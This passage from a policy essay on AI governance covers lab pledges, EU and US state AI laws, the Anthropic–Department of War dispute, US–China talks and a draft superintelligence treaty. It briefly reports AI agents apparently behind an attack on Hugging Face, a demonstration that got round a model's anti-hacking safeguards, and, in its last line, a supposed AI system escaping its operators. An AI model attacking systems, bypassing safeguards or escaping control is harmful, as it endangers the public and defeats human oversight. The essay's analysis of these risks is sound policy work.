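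*Quick detection* has improved more than any other condition. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since the company also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But only an outsider with access to the private report could have seen how close the estimate was to two. The public could read METR's conclusion, but much of the evidence for it had been removed.

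That access is recent, and only two labs are known to have granted it on any scale. The summer's incidents show how slowly information travelled without it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases more than three months after the earliest of them. In the two-lab example, a four-month delay would be tolerable as long as the monthly risk of their dealings ending stayed below about 16%. But the summer's incidents were accidents that the companies chose to report, and a lab that had deliberately skipped a safety test would have a strong reason not to report it.

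The labs lack *shared knowledge of the rules*, although they could develop it fairly quickly. "External auditor" could mean a nonprofit working on site or a consultancy filling in a checklist. Anthropic and OpenAI mean different things by "access", and six board committees will interpret the Accord separately, whereas Hadfield and Weingast's model relies on a single body to classify conduct. The Frontier Model Forum might become that body, but its members would then be writing the standard for their own conduct. The minimum standards due in January will be an early sign of whether the labs can agree on rules precise enough for violations to be clear.

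*Means of retaliation* are nearly absent. The powers of Europe could exclude France in 1840 and impose terms without it, but the Accord gives its signers no right to exclude anyone, and exclusion would do a lab little harm. A lab could answer a rival's breach by racing, as in the two-lab example, but racing would endanger the public. Milder collective penalties face legal obstacles. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, and a joint refusal to deal with an offender would look even more like collusion. Customers, employees and insurers can punish a lab more safely, but they did not negotiate the bargain and may disagree about when someone has broken it. Federal consumer-protection officials might treat a broken public promise as deception, but that penalty would not be informal.

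*Survival of changes in leadership* is still untested for everything agreed in 2026, because the same people still lead the companies that signed. Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, which would give new shareholders a say in promises the founders made. Its change of policy in February also shows that a pledge can end under the same leader if that leader's view of the competition changes.

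The condition that *no party is about to dominate* looks satisfied for now, since several labs are close together at the frontier, but the labs may not expect this to last. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that AI was probably making Anthropic about twice as fast at improving its models on well-specified tasks. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow, and a lab that expects this has a reason to secure the lead before it accepts limits. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's comment, made after the Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". A lab that believes this will regard falling behind as a danger in itself, and rivals who share the belief will find its promises of restraint hard to trust.

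## The record of AI laws and of state power over AI companies

Rivals who do not trust a lab's promise may trust it more once a legislature turns it into law. The European Union and several American states have begun to do this for developers of the most capable models. The labs' pledges took effect quickly but were easy to drop. A law improves on them only if it requires something of labs, has an enforcer and lasts.

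### What the laws require

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, as they stood in June 2026. All of them require developers to write a safety framework, assess their models for dangerous abilities, take steps to reduce the risks, and publish the framework, often with redactions. Nearly all also require developers to protect their model weights.

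The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, as CSIS notes. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, report serious incidents, and reduce "systemic" risks, including large-scale manipulation. The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

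The Act leaves many details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. A lab can show the Commission that it complies with the Act by following the code or in some other way. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary and negotiated, like an informal bargain, but a lab that rejects it must still obey the Act.

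California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December.

| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | Varies with severity, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
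| **Enforcer** | The Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. California's maximum fine for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of that company's revenue. A lab could commit several violations at once, and the bad publicity might cost it more than the fine. But the American fines alone would not deter a lab that expected to gain a great deal by releasing a model early.

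Illinois' SB 315 goes further than its two predecessors, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, by requiring outside evaluation. Earlier versions of both bills included the same requirement, but legislators removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. The final laws only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

### How the law uses the labs' own promises

SB 53 makes a large AI developer's own safety framework enforceable. The developer, not the state, decides which tests to run and how much risk is too much. It must publish those decisions and can be fined if it does not follow them. It may change the framework, but it must publish and explain any important change within 30 days.

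SB 53 makes it riskier for a lab to ignore a promise but hardly riskier to withdraw one. A lab could still drop a commitment openly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, or reduce its legal risk by promising less in the first place. The law does set a minimum, since it requires every large developer to have a framework.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having high cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that the company had not applied them. OpenAI denied the breach, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's reading of its own text would have been final under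 a voluntary pledge, but SB 53 lets the attorney general dispute it and ask a court to decide. The court can then act as the single interpreter required in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, which gives the FTC another way to enforce a company's public promises, even without a law on AI. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. If a lab advertised that independent experts test every model before release and then skipped the tests, the FTC would have a good case that the lab misled customers who chose it for its caution. A promise made to the White House would be harder to enforce this way, because few customers may have relied on it, and a promise that the company sincerely meant and later withdrew in public would be harder still.

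The FTC's usual remedy for a first offence is weak. The company signs a settlement in which it agrees not to mislead people again and accepts outside checks, often for 20 years. It generally pays no fine, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers. The heavy penalties come if the company breaks the settlement. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. The settlement gave the FTC a rule it could enforce, but the fine came eight years later, which is a long time in a race between AI labs.

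### Postponement and pre-emption

Lawmakers can postpone a law's requirements before they bind anyone. Besides its rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Omnibus, took effect and postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

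The delay did not release the labs from their own duties under the Act. It also required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its pledge without anyone's consent. Still, businesses that had spent money to meet the original deadline gained less than those that had waited. If legislators often postpone duties at the last minute, companies will learn to prepare late.

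In the United States, the main threat to the state laws comes from the federal government. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. That December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. The state laws have so far survived a hostile president because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Biden's executive order on AI did not survive, but CSIS traces the computing thresholds in many of the state bills back to it.

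Some labs also want a national law to replace state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes that Congress adopt the common core of the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to it, and bar states from regulating the same risks. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, report serious incidents, and face "enforceable consequences" if they broke the rules. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models by agreement, would have to evaluate the most capable ones before release.

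Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or equipment, the lab could release the model without penalty. A Congress or president that disliked the law could therefore undermine it by underfunding CAISI, without repealing it. The plan also departs from OpenAI's position in 2023, when, according to CSIS, the company openly advocated licences for powerful models, which a licensing body could refuse to grant.

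### Capture and slowness

Critics of regulation often fear *capture*, in which companies shape the laws meant to control them in their own favor, sometimes to keep competitors out. SB 53 does little to exclude them, since its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is easier to argue that the labs have obtained rules that are too lenient.

CSIS finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice became law. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and suppliers of computing power. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the shutdown requirement. CSIS sees the states as experimenting to discover which rules work, but the record would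 look the same if AI companies had defeated every rule that would have changed their behaviour. Because no state enacted the rejected duties, nobody has the evidence needed to distinguish these explanations, which is whether those duties would have prevented serious harm at a reasonable cost.

Even a law that copies current practice can be useful, because it prevents labs from abandoning that practice when competition gets fiercer. It also binds rivals that never promised anything, so a careful lab loses less by being careful. This may best explain why labs ask for such laws, and it doesn't require them to be selfless or cynical.

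Critics are right that legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect 18 months later. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. Parliaments can shorten the delay by setting general duties in law and leaving the technical details to a code or an agency, as the EU did. But this gives the agency more discretion and companies more reason to lobby it.

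But governments sometimes act quickly. In 2026 the US government twice took action against Anthropic within days or hours, using powers Congress had granted for other purposes.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The first case began with two contract clauses that barred defence and intelligence agencies from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The agencies had used Claude on these terms since 2024, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) did not then regard the terms as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for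 autonomous weapons, and that legislators had not foreseen the surveillance that AI would make possible.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records what happened next, most of it undisputed. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's leaders. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

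Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government's written justification is a four-page memorandum dated three days after those announcements, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, Michael emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

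The statute that Hegseth cited allows him to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. He must first consult officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough. It does not allow him to stop contractors from dealing with a company on unrelated work. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond before the penalty. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

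This was a considerable success for formal limits on the state. Lin had already suspended the measures with a preliminary order about a month after they began. The government did not rebut evidence that, without the order, Anthropic stood to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

The success was incomplete, because Hegseth had also acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael was still describing Anthropic as a designated risk in early September. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation, two to one.

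The second statute is broader, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". He also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

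Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department is running it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The appeals court instead stressed that Anthropic can build restrictions into a model during training, and that such restrictions had already stopped government users from doing some tasks. Both points can be true. A military buyer has good reason to care whether a model will refuse an order, but it can test the model or choose another supplier without calling the company a security risk.

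National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the ruling, the government could use the statute against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

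### The order of 12 June

The second case concerned models that were already on sale. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump set up his voluntary testing scheme, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

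Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, with no details of the danger. It could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way to get round Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and judged that it revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. The company argued that new releases would more or less stop if the government applied the same standard to every lab.

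Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. The law firm has more doubts about the legal basis. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had no such power.

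No court ruled on these questions before the order ended. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government and Anthropic were already negotiating. On 26 June Commerce exempted a group of "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of the risks in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms.

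Anthropic made four commitments to work more closely with the government, including giving it access to models before release, according to GovConWire. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI for pre-release testing, so it is unclear how much was new. It is also unclear whether the government had made the commitments a condition for lifting the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so without being ordered to, calling this a "short-term step".

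The episode combined formal and informal governance. The order was formal: it cited two legal provisions, and a lab that ignored it would have faced penalties. But it led to an informal bargain, in which one lab negotiated for its models and another limited a release on request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". A bargain made under such pressure can secure compliance quickly, but it may not last, because the labs have learned little about which conduct will prompt the government to intervene again.

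### Whether limits on the state matter as much

Hegseth's central argument was that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, not "unelected tech executives". Few people would want a company to hold a veto over national defence, and Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government. The June order also worked faster than any pledge or AI statute described so far. It stopped the use of a potentially dangerous model within hours, when New York's law was still six months from taking effect. If the danger had been as serious as the government feared, that speed could have been very valuable.

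Yet in the first dispute the state punished a lab for keeping a restriction that the lab considered necessary for safety. This is a problem both for people who rely on labs' restraint, which a government may penalise, and for people who rely on government, which may want fewer safeguards than the lab does. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its largest defence customer, at least for now, while competitors remained available. A less wealthy company might have dropped the restrictions.

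Coercion can also reduce the information available for oversight. Governments still learn a good deal about the models from what labs choose to tell them. Lin found that the measures against Anthropic had discouraged people from speaking. A lab has reason to say less if it expects an admission of weakness to lead to an unexplained order, or public criticism to lead to a boycott. Breaches would then take longer to detect.

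Limits on labs are more urgent in one respect, because a court can reinstate a contract or lift a ban, as Lin did, but cannot undo a catastrophe caused by a model. But limits on the state seem to matter about as much to whether the arrangement lasts, because officials can misuse the powers that restrain labs. If a president can direct those powers at critics, labs will seek protection from the president instead of following the rules. The FTC, for example, could independently enforce the labs' promises, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

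The state could still act quickly under these limits. A law could let an agency suspend a model at once, provided that the agency gave the lab written reasons, the suspension expired after a few weeks, and a judge could review it before then. Anthropic asked for something similar on the day of the June order, when it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. OpenAI's blueprint would not give its proposed evaluator the power to block releases. Ten days after the blueprint came out, the Commerce Department used an export law to block two models anyway.

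## Agreements between states on AI

The Commerce Department blocked two of Anthropic's models within hours, but it has no such power over a lab in China, and Beijing has none over Anthropic. For a rule to cover labs in both countries, both governments must accept it and keep choosing to uphold it.

### What states have agreed so far

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's report on a later summit, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement created no legal duty and required little of either side, since each government probably wants its own missiles under human control whatever the other does. By Helmke and Levitsky's test, it may be a common practice rather than a bargain.

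In September 2026 the United States and China held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited the White House, they announced a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dated that exchange to 27 November.

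The United States and China describe their dialogue on AI differently. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that it should prevent misunderstandings, let the two countries compare how they test advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command. China's foreign ministry calls it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military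 SI*.

The accounts differ more seriously over what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, and that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, and named no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance.

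Two other arrangements have more members. The network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, links government bodies that test models. They share methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot instruct anyone, and China is not a member. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024.

| Arrangement | Participants | Legally binding | Response to a breach |
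|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear understanding, 2024 | US and China | No | None published |
| Incident channel and dialogue, September 2026 | US and China | No | None published |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | US and China, by the American account | No | None published |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Yes | The parties consult one another |

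The convention is the only binding agreement on the list, and it barely addresses competition between AI labs. It mainly covers public authorities' use of AI, lets each state decide how to handle private companies, and excludes national defence. China took no part in drafting it. The United States signed it under Biden, but a state is obliged to carry it out only after ratifying it.

The incident channel addresses the problem more directly, but an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong, as Gilad Abiri points out in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin. Abiri thinks the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

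### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would go much further. The researchers wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects AI on its present course to end in disaster. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and that governments do not tolerate anything close to a 10% chance of extinction from other technologies.

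They also argue that no country can solve the problem by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, one of those countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The drafters expect most other countries to join for security, for access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions.

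The limits cover computing power, chips and research. The drafters measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

- The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
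- States would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

The ceiling is low enough that the makers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, could not legally train it again, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. This is an uncertain threshold like the one in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. The parties could change the ceiling later.

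The chip limit makes the ceiling harder to evade. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. But ten hidden groups of 16, with chips worth about $5 million in all, could reach the ceiling in ten weeks if the distance between them didn't slow them down. The limit therefore works only if inspectors can also find most of the chips.

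A state that broke the treaty would face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and if those failed, the coalition would disrupt its AI project. The coalition would be a powerful outside enforcer against a small country, but only China, perhaps with allies, could enforce the treaty against the United States, and vice versa. Between those two, the treaty would therefore remain an informal bargain, even with inspectors.

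Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up useful technology, impose losses on financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, create some openings for authoritarian control and end the American lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse, but someone who puts the danger of extinction far below 10% could reasonably reject the treaty. They also concede that the political will does not exist. Trump opposes a slowdown, and so does Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI. Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first, according to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. But he would restrict systems that could exceed their designed limits or change their own goals, which are close to the systems that Scher and colleagues fear. Negotiators might find some common ground there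 if they could agree on how to recognise such a system.

### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to monitor. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips, and only a few companies can make them. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors choose a site at short notice.

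A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, which show up in power records and satellite images. Finding out what happens inside is harder, because a chip training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running an old model for customers. The drafters hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips could report the difference, but engineers still have to develop them. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines. The United States and China would each have to admit the other's experts, or people they trust, to buildings full of commercial and perhaps military secrets.

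Nobody can yet verify progress in algorithms to the same standard. A better training method may need no extra chips, and a researcher can carry it across a border in their head. To detect such progress, the draft treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers, but whistleblowers would be least useful in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners. The FLOP limit would also have to fall as methods improved.

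The Shenzhen understanding is even harder to check. A weapon that requires human approval may need only a software change to operate without it, so an inspection would reveal little about how the weapon will work later. Even an officer who approves each use may simply accept whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

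A binding treaty does not make up for a lack of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development of biological weapons but gave nobody a routine right to inspect for them. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

But verification need not be perfect. In the earlier example of a breach that could win a permanent lead, a party with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps its promise only if the chance of winning that lead is below about 44%. Suppose a secret project would have a 60% chance of success if undetected. Inspectors who stopped a quarter of such projects would lower that chance to 45%, and slightly better inspectors would make restraint worthwhile. If the undetected project would have a 90% chance of success, inspectors would have to stop about half. These figures hold only if the parties know the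 odds, and a government convinced that it could fool the inspectors would ignore those odds.

### Restraint without a treaty

Governments have often limited dangerous technology by less formal means. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, 42 states coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. The arrangement has written lists of controlled goods and a small secretariat in Vienna, but it is not a treaty. Each member writes the lists into its own export law and decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The arrangement resembles the Basel accords on banking in this respect. A similar group for AI could agree which chips, model weights and chipmaking machines its members would not sell freely.

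The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its export control lists only by consensus. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has been able to block new controls aimed partly at itself. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other members instead adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. This is a fairly good answer to the problem of the Russian veto, but an arrangement of this kind mainly keeps technology from outsiders. China is not a member, and nothing in the arrangement limits what members may build for themselves.

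The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 did limit states' own arsenals. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait to negotiate. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises on Russia's behalf. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads under these pledges. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

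Neither side could check the other's reductions, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to complete them. Defenders of the initiatives can reply that a verified treaty might have taken too long, when the immediate fear was that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons. The promises were also easy to keep. With the Cold War ending, Bush no longer needed short-range missiles in Europe, and Gorbachev had good reason to bring warheads home. Parallel restraint may therefore suit AI uses that neither government values much, such as automated nuclear launch or help with designing pathogens, but it is poorly suited to the most capable models, which both governments want most.

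A third approach relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to gain decisive power. The state might begin by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Because each side expects this, neither makes an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers.

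The threat of sabotage addresses the commitment problem directly, because sabotage could give a declining state a less destructive way than war to stop a rival's rise. But the state would have to recognise a decisive project in time, which is harder than detecting a nuclear explosion because nobody knows which training run would settle the race. A nervous government might attack an ordinary commercial project, and one that expected sabotage might bury and disperse its computers, leaving its rival less able to monitor it and more fearful. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

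Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states can make the threat safer by spelling out in advance which projects would provoke an attack and how they would escalate, and by building large data centres away from cities. States could also let each other see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. These measures are sensible, but rivals that adopted them would have agreed on a definition of a breach, a scale of penalties and some form of inspection, which make up most of a treaty. The draft treaty is also close to their proposal, since it too ends in disrupting the offender's project.

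### Drafting before the crisis

If governments want neither a treaty nor the inspections that would make sabotage less dangerous, a disaster may change their minds. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argued in 2026 that durable AI governance may come only after a crisis, and that people should therefore draft it beforehand. Scher and colleagues also want measures ready for when world leaders decide to act.

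The aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident gives the argument some support. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. By 26 September governments had adopted a binding convention requiring states to notify others of such accidents. They could move that fast partly because the IAEA had already published guidelines on what to report. The convention also required little of them. Rules on the safety of the reactors themselves would have constrained governments more, but no agreed draft existed, and a convention on reactor safety came only in 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and contains no penalties.

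Waiting for a crisis is risky because the first serious accident with a very capable model might be irreversible. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes their treaty harder to verify, because chips spread, more companies learn to make them, and AI may speed up its own development. A crisis can also lead to little change. Within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, the United States had a voluntary accord with six companies and an alert channel with China, but no new federal law. A text drafted and tested early would also help governments that decided to act before a crisis.

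### States and the seven conditions

States are better placed than labs to meet two of the conditions. The *few parties* that could undo an AI agreement are, for now, mainly the United States and China, though Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two paused together, the rest of the world would catch up in only about two years. *Continued dealings* are close to certain, because neither country will go out of business as a lab might, and Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Particular channels of communication are much less secure. China suspended several military talks in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it too.

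Both countries also have ample *means of retaliation*, but they already use them for other purposes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign ministry called such controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. If Washington withholds its best chips however China behaves, it cannot threaten to withhold them after a breach unless it first sells some or promises to. Even that threat may be getting weaker. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. China can restrict exports of rare-earth minerals in return, but it faces much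 the same difficulty.

*Quick detection* is possible for new data centres but difficult for almost everything else. The alert channel would help with accidents that a government wants to report, but a government may prefer to stay silent, as the Soviet government did after Chernobyl until radiation reached Sweden and revealed the accident. An AI system that escaped its operators inside a military laboratory might leave no evidence abroad, or only evidence that looked like an ordinary cyberattack.

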